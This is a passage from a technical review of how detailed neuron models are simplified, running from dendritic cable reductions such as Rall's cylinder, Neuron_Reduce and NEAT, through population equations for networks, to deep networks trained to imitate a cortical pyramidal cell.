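where V is now the departure from rest and x the distance along the branch. The diameter is d, R<sub>m</sub> is the resistance of a square centimetre of membrane, R<sub>a</sub> measures the resistance of the cell's interior, and C<sub>m</sub> is the capacitance of a square centimetre of membrane. The length constant λ is the distance over which a steady voltage falls to 37% in a very long branch. For a dendrite 2 micrometres thick, with R<sub>m</sub> = 20,000 Ω·cm² and R<sub>a</sub> = 150 Ω·cm, λ comes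 to 0.82 millimetres. A branch a quarter as thick has half that. Quick signals fade sooner: with C<sub>m</sub> = 1 µF/cm², a voltage that oscillates 100 times a second falls to 37% in about 0.31 millimetres.

The cable equation has a voltage at every point, so it has infinitely many variables. A compartmental model keeps one voltage per segment, which is accurate as long as the segments are much shorter than λ. In *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, Amsalem, Eyal and colleagues (2020) found that making segments shorter than a tenth of λ did not further improve the match to spike times. For the dendrite above, a tenth of λ is about 80 micrometres. A point neuron treats the whole cell as one segment, but few dendritic trees are short enough relative to λ to justify that.

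### Rall's cylinder

In 1962 Wilfrid Rall found a case in which a whole branching tree collapses into one unbranched cable without any error at the soma. The key is how much current a long cable draws for a given voltage at its end. That conductance is proportional to the square root of two things multiplied together, the ease of flow along the inside (which grows as d²) and the leak through the membrane (which grows as d). So it grows as d<sup>3/2</sup>. If the diameters at a branch point satisfy

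d<sub>parent</sub><sup>3/2</sup> = d<sub>1</sub><sup>3/2</sup> + d<sub>2</sub><sup>3/2</sup>,

then the two daughters together draw exactly what a continuation of the parent would have drawn, and the soma cannot tell the difference.

A parent branch with two equal daughters must be 2<sup>2/3</sup> ≈ 1.59 times as thick as each daughter. If each daughter is 1 micrometre thick and 100 micrometres long, the parent is 1.59 micrometres thick and its λ is 1.26 times theirs. A 126-micrometre extension of the parent can then replace the two daughters, with the same total membrane area. One can collapse the whole tree this way, working inwards from the tips.

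The conditions are strict. Every branch point must obey the 3/2 rule, and every tip must be the same distance from the soma in units of λ. The membrane must be passive and uniform. Synapses must inject a current that doesn't depend on the local voltage. Amsalem and colleagues point out that pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, don't meet the geometric conditions because they have one long apical dendrite and several short basal ones.

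Active channels break the passive condition because their conductance changes with voltage. The cable equation is then no longer linear, so the response to two inputs is no longer the sum of the responses to each.

Clustered inputs break the last condition even where the membrane is passive. A synapse opens a conductance g, and the current through it shrinks as the local voltage nears the synapse's reversal potential E. At a site with input resistance R (the local voltage change per unit of current), the steady voltage change is V = E·gR/(1 + gR). On a thin branch with R = 500 megaohms, E = 70 millivolts above rest and g = 1 nanosiemens, one synapse gives 23 millivolts. Two at the same site give 35, so the second adds half as much as the first. If the two sit on separate, weakly coupled branches, each gives nearly its full 23. Rall's cylinder puts both arrangements at the same point, so it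 gives the same voltage for both. It also omits the opposite effect of NMDA receptors, which make neighbouring inputs strengthen one another.

### Keeping the path to the soma

Neuron_Reduce, the method of Amsalem and colleagues, works without Rall's constraints on the shape of the dendritic tree. It replaces each dendrite that leaves the soma, with all its branches, by one cylinder with the same membrane properties. The cylinder's length and diameter are chosen to match the original dendrite's input resistance at the soma end and its transfer resistance from the most remote tip, which is the voltage at the soma per unit of current injected at that tip. The method then moves every synapse and ion channel to the point on the cylinder with the same transfer resistance to the soma as its original site. Synapses placed in the same segment share one set of equations but keep their own activation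 times.

This cut the number of segments from 642 to 50 in a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of rat cortex. Simulating 50 seconds of the cell's activity with 10,000 synapses then took 68.7 seconds instead of 2,906, a 42-fold speedup. Speedups ranged from 40-fold to 250-fold across cell types and synapse numbers. The large speedups require both fewer segments and shared synapses, since either alone saves rather little time.

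The method matches the two models using steady currents, so for a passive tree it preserves the total charge that reaches the soma but not the peak of a brief signal. With all channels active and random input, the full model fired at 11.8 spikes per second and the reduced one at 11.3. The reduced model scored 0.8 on a measure of how many spikes in each model occurred at nearly the same time as a spike in the other, where 1 is perfect. In a wider test on 88 models of cortical cells, the average scores for the eight cell types ranged from 0.43 to 0.86, a wide spread for a method meant to work on any neuron.

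The reduced model matched the detailed one poorly when synapses had NMDA receptors and the cell fired slowly, and the match improved above about 7 spikes per second. Many cortical cells spend most of their time below that rate. The mismatch arises because lumping the branches together lowers the input resistance at each synapse, so a local cluster of synapses raises the voltage less than it would on its own thin branch. Amsalem and colleagues also activated 12 synapses on one branch in different orders. With NMDA receptors present, the reduced model's peak voltage at the soma was too high by 4.8 millivolts on average. When they measured each response relative to the response to the soma-to-tip order, the two models differed by only about 0.35 millivolts. The reduced model's responses still distinguished the orders, but an extra 5 millivolts is a sizeable part of the gap between rest and threshold.

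They say that anyone who wants to preserve very local dendritic events should model the full tree. They defend the reduction by arguing that a cell in a large circuit probably receives scattered rather than clustered input. Further work on the reduction can't settle whether this is true, because it is a claim about brains.

### Keeping the branches apart

Wybo and colleagues, in *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses*, also keep the local resistances. The modeller picks a set of sites on the cell, injects a steady current at each in turn, and records the voltage at all of them, which gives a resistance matrix Z. The reduced model has one segment per site, and its unknown leaks and couplings between neighbours form a conductance matrix G. For the reduced model to respond like the full one, G times Z must equal the identity matrix, which gives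 a set of linear equations for the unknowns.

In an invented cell with two sites, a current of 0.1 nanoamperes into the soma raises the soma by 10 millivolts and the dendritic site by 8. The same current into the dendrite raises the dendrite by 50 millivolts and the soma by 8. Dividing these voltage changes by the current gives a matrix of resistances. Inverting it gives a coupling conductance of 1.83 nanosiemens and leak conductances of 9.63 nanosiemens at the soma and 0.46 in the dendrite. A two-segment model with these values reproduces all four voltages. Neuron_Reduce would preserve the 10- and 8-millivolt responses but reduce the 50-millivolt response, which determines whether NMDA receptors at the dendritic site open.

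The method next unblocks the ion channels one type at a time and chooses their densities so that the matrices agree at several voltages. It then sets the capacitances to match the slowest decay of the full cell and adjusts the leak currents so that both models rest at the same voltage.

With active channels only at the soma, 97% of spikes in a simplified layer 5 pyramidal cell and 89% in a simplified Purkinje cell, a large neuron of the cerebellum, fell within 6 milliseconds of a spike in the full model. With active dendrites and heavy random input, accuracy improved up to about three segments per 100 micrometres of dendrite and then levelled off. The number of segments needed also depends on the computation. In a layer 5 cell, a spike at the soma that coincides with input to the far apical dendrite sets off a burst. A version with 11 segments reproduced this burst. When Wybo and colleagues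 removed the segments along the apical trunk, leaving five, the dendrite could still produce a calcium spike, but pairing the somatic spike with dendritic input no longer set off a burst.

They also worked out when it is safe to delete a branch and move its synapses to the nearest surviving segment. Let ΔR be the difference in input resistance between the old site and the new one, ḡ a synapse's average conductance and δg its fluctuation around that average. A constant correction to the synapse's strength is enough if

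δg·ΔR is much smaller than 1 + ḡ·ΔR.

This is the kind of measurable ratio that physicists have for fluids. With ΔR = 400 megaohms and a steady background of 10 nanosiemens, a fluctuation of 1 nanosiemens gives a ratio of 0.4 to 5, and the move is harmless. When ten synapses of 1 nanosiemens open together on a quiet branch, the ratio is 4 to a little over 1, and the move is no longer harmless. Clusters that trigger NMDA spikes fall in the second case, though Wybo and colleagues could make the move work for a single isolated cluster by also adjusting the voltage at which its receptors open. Consistent with this, an earlier study by Wybo, Torben-Nielsen and colleagues (2019) found that a dendritic tree has far fewer independent compartments than branches, and that synaptic input can change the number of compartments.

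*The Neural Analysis Toolkit Unifies Semi-Analytical Techniques* (Wybo, 2026) presents the software version, NEAT, which now also handles calcium concentrations. On the layer 5 cell, it reduced the number of segments about tenfold and the run time by a similar factor. The exact shape of a calcium spike could differ from the full model's, but the accompanying spikes matched in time. The tenfold speedup is not directly comparable to Neuron_Reduce's 250-fold, because the two figures come from different numbers of synapses and segments, and users of either method can trade speed for detail.

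### Dendrites inside a point neuron

Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Dendritic computations captured by an effective point neuron model*, removed the dendrites altogether and put their effect into the input current. They applied an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter to the dendrite of a pyramidal cell in a slice of rat hippocampus, separately and then together, while they recorded at the soma. An ordinary point neuron adds the two currents. The measured current differed from that sum, and the missing conductance was proportional to the product of the two separate conductances. This suggests a correction with one term per pair of inputs:

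I<sub>syn</sub> = Σ g<sub>i</sub>(E<sub>i</sub> − V) + Σ α<sub>ij</sub> g<sub>i</sub> g<sub>j</sub> (E<sub>ij</sub> − V)

The coefficient α<sub>ij</sub> depends on where the two synapses are and on the delay between them, but not on their strengths. It is zero if both synapses are on the soma, and for inputs on thin branches it is large only when the two share a branch. E<sub>ij</sub> is a reversal potential that the modeller assigns to the pair.

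For a simulated hippocampal cell, the uncorrected point neuron's peak response was off by 249% for one excitatory and one inhibitory input, 21% for two excitatory inputs and 33% for two inhibitory inputs. With the correction, its response curves almost overlapped the cell's, even with 15 inputs of each kind arriving at random times. The corrected point neuron also responded more strongly to inputs that arrived in sequence from tip to soma than in the reverse order, detected coincident inputs, and reproduced how inhibition can block excitation further out on the same branch. *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network* (2023) also offers some support, since its small network learned a similar pairwise rule when trained on a neuron's responses.

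The drawback is the number of coefficients, one for each pair of synapses, or N(N − 1)/2 for N synapses. Thirty synapses need 435, and 10,000 need about 50 million. The detailed model that the point neuron was meant to replace has only a few hundred segments. Li and colleagues found that most coefficients are too small to change the response by 5%, so a simulation could skip them. If 10,000 synapses were spread evenly over 100 branches and only pairs on the same branch counted, about half a million would remain. A simulation could handle that many, especially as few synapses are active at once, provided that the many small effects left out do not add up to a large one.

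The correction covers only pairs of inputs, and Li and colleagues tested it only below the firing threshold, with simulated synapses that had no NMDA receptors. They say it may not capture dendritic spikes, which might need coefficients that change with voltage or terms for three or more inputs. In a neuron with ten thousand synapses, there could be about 170 billion terms for triples alone.

### Exact, controlled and fitted

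Few of these simplifications are exact. Rall's cylinder gives the exact voltage at the soma, but only under conditions that hardly any real cell meets. Matching the resistance matrix is also exact for steady currents in a passive tree, provided the chosen sites include the branch points between them.

Setting the fast gate to equilibrium, cutting a branch into short segments and moving weakly fluctuating synapses are controlled approximations, because in each case one can tell in advance from a ratio when the error will be small. The pairwise correction of Li and colleagues is nearly as well controlled for weak inputs, but becomes less so as inputs grow strong enough to trigger dendritic spikes.

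The other simplifications are fits, including the merger of n and h, the coefficients of FitzHugh–Nagumo, the threshold and reset of an integrate-and-fire model, and most treatments of active dendrites. Neuron_Reduce calculates its cylinders without tuning, but it too has no error bound when channels are active. Close, Torben-Nielsen and De Schutter (2014), in *Reduction of multi-compartmental biophysical models by incremental, automated retuning*, say that reducing active models generally requires retuning their parameters. Their method merges a few segments at a time, retunes the model after each round, and stops when the chosen properties drift out of tolerance. A fitted model can be trusted for little beyond the inputs used to tune it.

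Nearly all the errors above are measured against a detailed simulation, which is itself fitted to data. Detailed models can have tens of thousands of parameters, but experimenters can record from only a few sites on a dendrite. Wybo and colleagues fitted a small model directly to recorded voltages, and it matched the recordings better than one they made by building a detailed model and then reducing it.

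## Replacing many neurons with a few population equations

Even with a single voltage per cell, a model of a cortical column has tens of thousands of variables. Population models replace them with a few averages. The function to be preserved is the population's activity, and how well these models preserve it depends largely on the kind of input each neuron receives.

### Why averages can be enough

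Suppose a neuron has 1,000 excitatory inputs, each of which fires at random five times a second and raises the voltage by 0.2 millivolts. In any 10 milliseconds, about 50 input spikes arrive, give or take 7, so the voltage rises by about 10 millivolts, give or take 1.4. Each input has such a small effect that it hardly matters which ones fired. The total follows a bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and variance. Modellers can therefore calculate the neuron's firing rate from those two numbers, using a formula called a transfer function.

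If the neuron instead has only 10 inputs, and each spike raises its voltage by 20 millivolts, the mean rise is still 10 millivolts. But no input arrives in 61% of the windows, and in the others a single spike may be enough to make the cell fire, so the mean and variance no longer describe what happens.

The inputs must also be nearly independent. If the spike counts of the 1,000 weak inputs have a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, the variance of their sum is 11 times what it would be without the correlation. Such a correlation would be hard to detect in any one pair of cells.

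Real neurons can also respond to the speed of the fluctuations. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes an experiment on 30 pyramidal cells from mouse visual cortex, in which researchers separately controlled the mean voltage and the size and speed of its fluctuations. Speed strongly affected firing in some cells and barely affected it in others. In simulated neurons, a transfer function with a fixed threshold fitted the firing rates with a score of about 85%, compared with 99% when the threshold could shift with all three quantities.

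### Wilson and Cowan's equations

Wilson and Cowan (1972) introduced the best-known population model in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Interactions in Localized Populations of Model Neurons*. They drew an analogy with fluids and used two variables, E and I, which are the proportions of excitatory and inhibitory cells that fire per unit of time.

A cell fires if it has recovered from its last spike and its input exceeds its threshold. Wilson and Cowan treated these two conditions as independent, so they could multiply the proportions of cells that meet them:

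τ dE/dt = −E + (k<sub>e</sub> − r<sub>e</sub>E) S<sub>e</sub>(c<sub>1</sub>E − c<sub>2</sub>I + P)

τ′ dI/dt = −I + (k<sub>i</sub> − r<sub>i</sub>I) S<sub>i</sub>(c<sub>3</sub>E − c<sub>4</sub>I + Q)

The first bracket in each equation stands for the cells ready to fire, and shrinks as activity rises because more cells are recovering. The four c's measure the strength of the connections within and between the two groups, and P and Q are inputs from outside. S is an S-shaped curve that gives the proportion of cells above threshold. It has this shape because thresholds vary, so a weak input excites almost no cells, and the curve levels off once the input is strong enough to excite them all.

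The equations can have two stable states, and the population's history determines which one it occupies. They can also produce rhythms that speed up as the stimulus gets stronger.

To reach this form, Wilson and Cowan replaced activity at each instant with its average over a few milliseconds. They compared the equations with and without this averaging for excitatory cells alone. The original equations typically produced a fading ripple that the averaged ones lacked, but both settled at the same level. They argued that the ripple could not carry information about a stimulus, because its period depended almost entirely on the cells' recovery time. The averaging works if cells sum their input for longer than they take to recover. Wilson and Cowan estimated that cells sum input for about 4 milliseconds and recover in 1 to 2 milliseconds, which is only a two- to fourfold difference.

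The averages also require neighbouring cells to respond alike, which Wilson and Cowan inferred from recordings of the cortex. The equations aren't derived from any particular type of spiking neuron. Schwalger, Deger and Gerstner (2016), in *Towards a theory of cortical columns*, note that even when modellers match such equations to a simulated population's steady activity, the equations respond incorrectly to rapid changes in input.

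### Balanced networks

If a neuron summed thousands of weak, independent inputs, their fluctuations would mostly average out, so it would receive an almost steady current and should fire almost regularly. Yet cortical neurons fire very irregularly. In *Chaotic Balanced State in a Model of Cortical Circuits*, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky (1998) analysed a network that may explain this, in which strong excitation and strong inhibition nearly cancel.

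For example, suppose a neuron receives 10,000 excitatory inputs that each fire five times a second and contribute 0.2 millivolts per spike. In 10 milliseconds they would raise the voltage by an average of 100 millivolts, several times the distance to threshold, with a standard deviation of 4.5. An equal number of inhibitory inputs with the same rate and strength would lower it by the same average amount, with the same standard deviation. The averages cancel, leaving fluctuations around zero with a standard deviation of 6.3 millivolts. If excitation slightly outweighs inhibition, the cell sits below threshold and fires when a chance fluctuation carries it across.

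Nobody has to tune the network to achieve this. If excitation gets ahead, the inhibitory cells fire more and bring it back. In a very large network, any mismatch between the means would be enormous, so the firing rates must settle where the means cancel in both populations:

J<sub>EE</sub>r<sub>E</sub> + J<sub>E0</sub>r<sub>0</sub> = J<sub>EI</sub>r<sub>I</sub>

J<sub>IE</sub>r<sub>E</sub> + J<sub>I0</sub>r<sub>0</sub> = J<sub>II</sub>r<sub>I</sub>

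Here r<sub>E</sub> and r<sub>I</sub> are the rates of the two populations, r<sub>0</sub> is the rate of the outside input, and each J is a connection strength. With strengths of 1, 1 and 2 in the upper equation and 1, 0.8 and 1.8 in the lower one, both populations fire at the rate r<sub>0</sub>. If the outside input doubles, so do both rates. The neurons' thresholds do not appear in the equations. In an earlier paper, van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky stressed that this linear response emerges from highly nonlinear neurons, and found that the network reacts to a change in input much faster than a single neuron integrates its inputs.

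Individual spikes are chaotic, but the correlations between cells vanish as the network grows, so the population rates are predictable. Such a network would have difficulty storing information for long in an exact spike pattern, which favours dropping the spikes from the description. But the result assumes random wiring, which brains don't have.

### An exact pair of equations

Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin (2015), in *Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons*, found a spiking network that two equations describe exactly. Its cells are quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons, point neurons whose voltage amplifies itself:

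dV/dt = V² + η + Jr + I(t)

When V reaches infinity, the cell spikes and V resets to minus infinity. This equation approximates any type I neuron near its threshold. The term Jr is the input from the rest of the network, where r is the population's firing rate, and I(t) is an outside input common to all cells. Excitability, η, differs from cell to cell. Without other input, a cell with positive η fires at a rate of √η/π, and a cell with negative η stays silent.

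The derivation needs four assumptions:

- Every neuron connects to every other with the same strength, and synapses act instantly.
- Each cell's η stays fixed over time.
- The values of η follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails. Half the cells lie within a distance Δ of the centre η̄.
- There are infinitely many cells.

The voltages then also settle into a Lorentzian distribution. Its centre is the mean voltage v and its half-width is πr, so r and v determine how the voltages of the whole population are spread. They also determine its future:

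dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

dv/dt = v² + η̄ + Jr + I(t) − π²r²

This closure is exact. Montbrió and colleagues had to assume that the voltages converge to the Lorentzian shape, but according to *Heterogeneous populations of quadratic integrate-and-fire neurons* (2024), mathematicians have since proved that they do.

The simplest case has no coupling and no outside input, with Δ = 1 and η̄ = 0. When r and v are constant, the lower equation gives v² = π²r², and the upper one requires v to be negative, so v = −πr. Substituting this into the upper equation gives 1/π = 2πr², so r = 1/(π√2) ≈ 0.225 and v = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71. If one unit of time is 10 milliseconds, each cell fires about 22.5 spikes per second on average.

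Averaging √η/π over the individual cells gives the same 0.225, but almost none of the cells fire at that rate. Half are silent, and a quarter fire faster than 0.318. The negative mean voltage comes from the silent cells.

When the neurons are coupled, the equations can have two stable states. With J = 15, η̄ = −5 and Δ = 1, r is about 0.08 in one and 1.03 in the other. Montbrió and colleagues simulated 10,000 such neurons in the low state and applied an extra current for 30 units of time. The network jumped to the high state and stayed there after the current ended. The two equations reproduced the whole response, including fading oscillations caused by many cells briefly firing together, which traditional rate equations miss.

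The equations also predicted that a rhythmic input could make the population's rate chaotic, and the simulated network did the same. But when Montbrió and colleagues started the equations from the simulated network's r and v, the solution soon diverged from the simulation. The equations describe an infinite network, which differs slightly from the simulated one of 10,000 cells, and chaos amplifies the difference. Even an exact reduction can therefore forecast chaotic activity only in the short term, though it can still describe the kind of activity correctly.

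Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. Simulations with Gaussian or uniform distributions of η gave very similar behaviour. *Exact finite-dimensional description for networks of globally coupled spiking neurons* (2022) adds a few variables to the original two, and *Pulse shape and voltage-dependent synchronization in spiking neuron networks* (2023) explains that r and v alone are enough in the long run if the differences between cells, or the noise they receive, follow a Lorentzian distribution. *A new generation of reduction methods for networks of neurons* (2022) extends the approach to neurons with more realistic synapses and a slow recovery current, represented by its population average. All-to-all coupling remains a poor match for the cortex, where a neuron connects to only a small fraction of the cells around it.

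### Populations of a few hundred cells

Schwalger and colleagues dropped the assumption that populations are infinitely large, noting that a cortical column contains only about 50 to 2,000 neurons of any one type. The upper layers of a barrel column, for example, have about 1,700 pyramidal cells and 100 fast-spiking inhibitory cells. If each cell fires 20 times a second, the 100 inhibitory cells produce about 10 spikes in 5 milliseconds, give or take 3. This fluctuation of about 30% affects every cell that receives their output.

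Their derivation starts from integrate-and-fire neurons with random spiking and a threshold that rises after each spike, a model that experimenters can fit to recorded cells. It has three main steps:

1. Treat the input to every cell of a type as the same, namely the average over the population that sends it. This replaces sparse random connections with weaker connections between all cells.
2. Let a neuron's chance of firing depend on when it last fired and on the population's past activity, instead of on its whole history of spikes.
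3. At each time step, calculate the expected number of spikes and draw the actual number at random around it.

The third step needs a correction because neurons that have just fired can't fire again immediately. Suppose cells would fire at 50 spikes per second if all were ready, but 20 out of 100 are recovering. The expected rate is 80% of 50, or 40. If a chance burst raises the number recovering to 30, the expected rate falls to 35. A surplus of spikes is therefore followed by a deficit, which a model that only added random noise to a rate equation would not reproduce. The corrected equations include recent activity, so they have more than one variable per population, but their size doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

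Schwalger and colleagues checked the equations against simulations of the full spiking networks. In one network, two excitatory populations of 400 cells competed through 200 inhibitory cells, so that one was very active while the other was quiet. Random fluctuations made them swap roles from time to time, which would never happen with infinitely many cells. The equations reproduced how long each population stayed dominant.

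The largest test was a column of about 80,000 neurons in eight populations. The equations matched the size of the fluctuations and the average response to a brief input from the thalamus, the brain's relay station for the senses, though they slightly underestimated an oscillation when the input ended. Simulating ten seconds of activity took 6.6 seconds instead of 811. The equations assume dense wiring, but they worked here with fewer than 14% of possible connections present. They were less accurate for small networks with sparse connections, and when individual synapses were strong.

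### Master-equation models

Another approach to finite populations uses neurons' transfer functions to build a master equation, which describes how the probabilities of a system's possible states change over time. In the version that *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* reviews, the state is the fraction of each population that fires in a short time bin, such as 5 milliseconds. Given the current state, each neuron fires in the next bin with a probability set by its transfer function. For 2,000 cells that fire at about 10 spikes per second, the measured rate varies by about 1 spike per second from bin to bin.

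This reduction requires five assumptions. Activity in each time bin depends only on the bin before it. Neurons respond as if their input were steady, and they fire independently given the state. Each neuron fires at most once per bin, and all neurons in a population are alike. The bin must be long enough for correlations to fade, but short enough to treat input as steady, rule out repeated firing, and follow changes in activity.

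Tracking the probability of every state would be too expensive, so modellers keep only the means and covariances. The equation for the mean rate ν of a single population is

T dν/dt = F(ν) − ν + ½F″(ν)c

where T is the length of the bin, F the transfer function, F″ its curvature and c the variance of the activity. The last term is there because fluctuations shift the average of a curved function, as they do for the products of velocities in turbulence. The variance needs its own equation, which would again depend on higher statistics. Modellers cut off the sequence there, which works if the fluctuations are small.

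The review corrects a mistake in the published equation for the covariances. Let g be the gain, the change in the transfer function's output per unit change in the population's rate. In a single population, the corrected variance is 2/(1 + g) times the old one. With strong inhibitory feedback, say g = −0.5, the old equation underestimates the variance fourfold. Exact solutions of the master equation support the correction, but nobody has yet compared it with a spiking network. The whole-brain versions leave out the covariances, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

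Researchers tested an earlier model that used the old equation against 10,000 simulated spiking neurons with 5% random connectivity. The model reproduced the distributions of activity and the mean voltages, but it slightly overestimated firing rates and underestimated voltage fluctuations, probably because the simulated cells were slightly synchronised. It also did not reproduce a resonance at about 50 cycles per second or the long drop in voltage after a strong stimulus. The drop comes from fatigue that builds up in the cells. A transfer function for steady input does not track this buildup, so later versions add the slow fatigue variable.

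### Variables that carry a computation

So far, the coarse variables have been averages over cells of one type. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks that perform tasks using a few variables of a different kind. The units have graded activity instead of spikes. The connection strength from unit j to unit i is a random number plus m<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>/N, where N is the number of units and m and n are lists with one entry per unit. The matrix of m<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>/N terms has rank one, and adding more pairs of lists raises the rank.

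The structured part of the wiring affects the units through a single number,

κ = (1/N) Σ n<sub>j</sub> φ<sub>j</sub>

where φ<sub>j</sub> is the activity of unit j. The list n says how much each unit counts towards κ, and unit i receives an input of κm<sub>i</sub> in return. With 3,500 units there are about 12 million connections, but in a large network the theory needs only κ and a few statistics of the random part.

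In a simple case without random connections, half the entries of m are +1 and half are −1, and n is twice m. Each unit's activity is the hyperbolic tangent of its input, so it lies between −1 and 1. The network's steady states satisfy κ = 2 tanh(κ), and the stable ones are at about κ = 1.9 and κ = −1.9. In both, half the units are strongly positive and half are strongly negative, so the average activity is zero. A model of only the average activity would be exactly right, but its output would be the same for both states.

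Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this to design networks for particular tasks. In one task, the network had to respond to stimulus A and ignore stimulus B. They set n to the input pattern of A, and m to the weights from the network to an output unit. Stimulus A then raises κ, which drives the output, while B has almost no effect on κ. The random connections add errors that shrink as 1/√N. Rank-two networks could reverse the rule when a cue signalled a different context, or judge one of two noisy features and ignore the other. Individual units responded to mixtures of the stimulus and the choice, as real cortical neurons do, and it was hard to tell from their activity how simple the underlying process was.

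A coarse description of these networks preserves task performance, which the averages in earlier models don't guarantee. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) shows that a network of rank R has R collective variables and, with enough distinct populations, can approximate any dynamical system with R variables. A few equations are enough only for tasks that need few variables, and recordings can help show how many a brain uses.

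The networks have this property by design. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic conjecture that low-rank structure also explains the behaviour of other networks, since any matrix has a low-rank approximation, but they say it is unclear when the approximation preserves the computation. Unlike most real neurons, the units in their model can also have negative activity and both excite and inhibit their targets.

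### Where averages fail

Approximate theories often predict the kind of activity correctly but its details less well. *Coherent Dynamics in Networks of Soft-Threshold Integrate-and-Fire Neurons on the Ring* (Forbes, Grossman and colleagues, 2025) derives equations for the average voltage in a ring of spiking neurons. The equations correctly predicted the steady activity, oscillations, stationary patterns and travelling waves in a simulation of 1,000 cells. But the simulated oscillations were generally smaller than predicted and occurred over a narrower range of settings. Simulating more cells would not remove the error entirely, because the equations omit some effects of fluctuations that occur at any network size.

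Strong inputs can make population equations less accurate because a few spikes can decide whether a cell fires. Schwalger and colleagues expect their theory to break down if a few "outlier" neurons drive the activity. Synchrony can also reduce accuracy because the neurons no longer fire independently. Montbrió and colleagues show that a small set of variables can still describe a network with synchrony, but their network is a special one, and master-equation models remain most reliable when firing is irregular and only weakly correlated.

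A model that averages over the wrong group of neurons can fail when a network has structured wiring and metastable states, which last for a while and then change abruptly. In Schwalger and colleagues' network of two competing populations, a model that merged the excitatory cells into one group would show almost the same total activity whichever population was dominant, so the switch between them, the most important event in the network, would nearly disappear. Splitting the group solves this problem because the two populations are known in advance, but in the cortex the relevant groups may overlap or change from task to task.

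A model that perfectly predicts a population's average firing rate can still discard most of the information in the population's activity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 neurons fire in a certain time bin. A population model keeps only the count, which has 1,001 possible values and so can carry at most about 10 bits. But there are about 2<sup>282</sup> ways to choose which 50 neurons fire, so the pattern could carry up to 282 bits. How much of that capacity a brain uses is an empirical question. Neurons with similar responses leave much of it unused, and in a chaotic balanced network much of the pattern may be noise. Cells that prefer different stimuli use some of it, and averaging across them loses information about which stimulus is present.

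All these derivations also start from point neurons or simpler units. They can show that a population of point neurons has a good coarse description. But if the effect of an input to a real dendrite depends on which neighbouring inputs are active, the total input to a cell no longer determines its response, and the averaging fails at its first step, however many cells there are.

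## Imitating a detailed neuron model with artificial networks

One way to find out how much dendrites transform a cell's inputs is to train an artificial neural network to copy a detailed model of the cell. The network receives the same input spikes as the cell model and learns to predict the model's spikes and the voltage at its soma, which together count as the cell's function here. If a small network succeeds, the dendrites' effect can be summarized simply. If only large networks succeed, the cell may be complicated, or those networks may be poorly suited to copying it.

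### Copying a layer 5 cell

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, imitated a compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. The model has 639 segments, and the dendritic ones have 12 kinds of ion channel. Each segment received one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs. The excitatory synapses had AMPA receptors, whose conductance does not depend on voltage, and NMDA receptors.

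The input was random, and the spike rate on each line drifted up and down, slowly in some simulations and within tens of milliseconds in others. The whole cell received up to 800 excitatory and 800 inhibitory spikes every 100 milliseconds. The maximum is equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses firing four times a second. The cell fired about once a second on average.

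The copy was a temporally convolutional network. At each millisecond, a unit in its first layer takes a weighted sum of the input spikes over a preceding time window and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. Units in later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer below. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's predictions match the cell model's spikes and voltage. As a test, Beniaguev and colleagues copied an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 inputs. A network with one hidden unit was enough, and they could read the neuron's membrane time constant from the network's weights.

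They scored the copies by AUC, the area under the curve of correct detections against false alarms. The network rates how likely each millisecond is to contain a spike, and the AUC is the chance that a random millisecond with a spike gets a higher rating than a random one without. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There can still be many errors when the AUC is close to 1, because the cell is silent for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. At an AUC of 0.99, an average of about ten silent milliseconds in every second are rated higher than a given spike.

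For the layer 5 cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9769, meaning it ranked about 23 silent milliseconds per second above the average spike. A network with seven layers of 128 units reached 0.9911, which cut that number to about 9. It also predicted the voltage at the soma with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts and accounted for 94.6% of the voltage's variance. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the necessary depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the team works, gives the size as 600 to 900 artificial units, or about five to seven layers of 128.

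This copy runs several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model but does not reproduce its spikes exactly. To turn ratings into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a cutoff that wrongly labels 0.2% of silent milliseconds as spikes, which gives two false alarms a second for a cell that fires once a second. Some of these are probably real spikes predicted at slightly the wrong time, because a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

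### What NMDA receptors add

Beniaguev and colleagues then removed the NMDA receptors and raised the number of input spikes to keep the cell firing about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913, as good as the seven-layer network's for the full cell. A network with a single hidden unit still failed, so other mechanisms also make the cell more complicated than an integrate-and-fire neuron.

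The weights of the shallow network suggest two reasons why the cell became easier to copy without NMDA receptors. Neighbouring inputs no longer strengthened one another, and inputs to the apical tuft, a large region at the far end of the cell's longest dendrite, had almost no effect on the cell's spikes. The weights for these tuft inputs were close to zero, even though the dendrite could still produce calcium spikes.

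A single branch is simple to imitate, even with its NMDA receptors. Beniaguev and colleagues used a network with four hidden units to reproduce the effect on the soma of a mouse pyramidal cell branch with nine synapses. They trained the network on random input, but it also predicted the response when the synapses fired one after another in various orders. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the detailed model's peak voltage, compared with 0.86 for an earlier formula that scores how closely a sequence runs from tip to soma. The full cell needed a much larger network because it has many such branches, and their effects combine.

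### The same cell with 5,329 parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues warned that the size of their network was only an upper bound on the cell's complexity, since training might have missed a much smaller network. They tried only two kinds of network, and released their simulated data so that others could look for smaller networks that imitate the cell.

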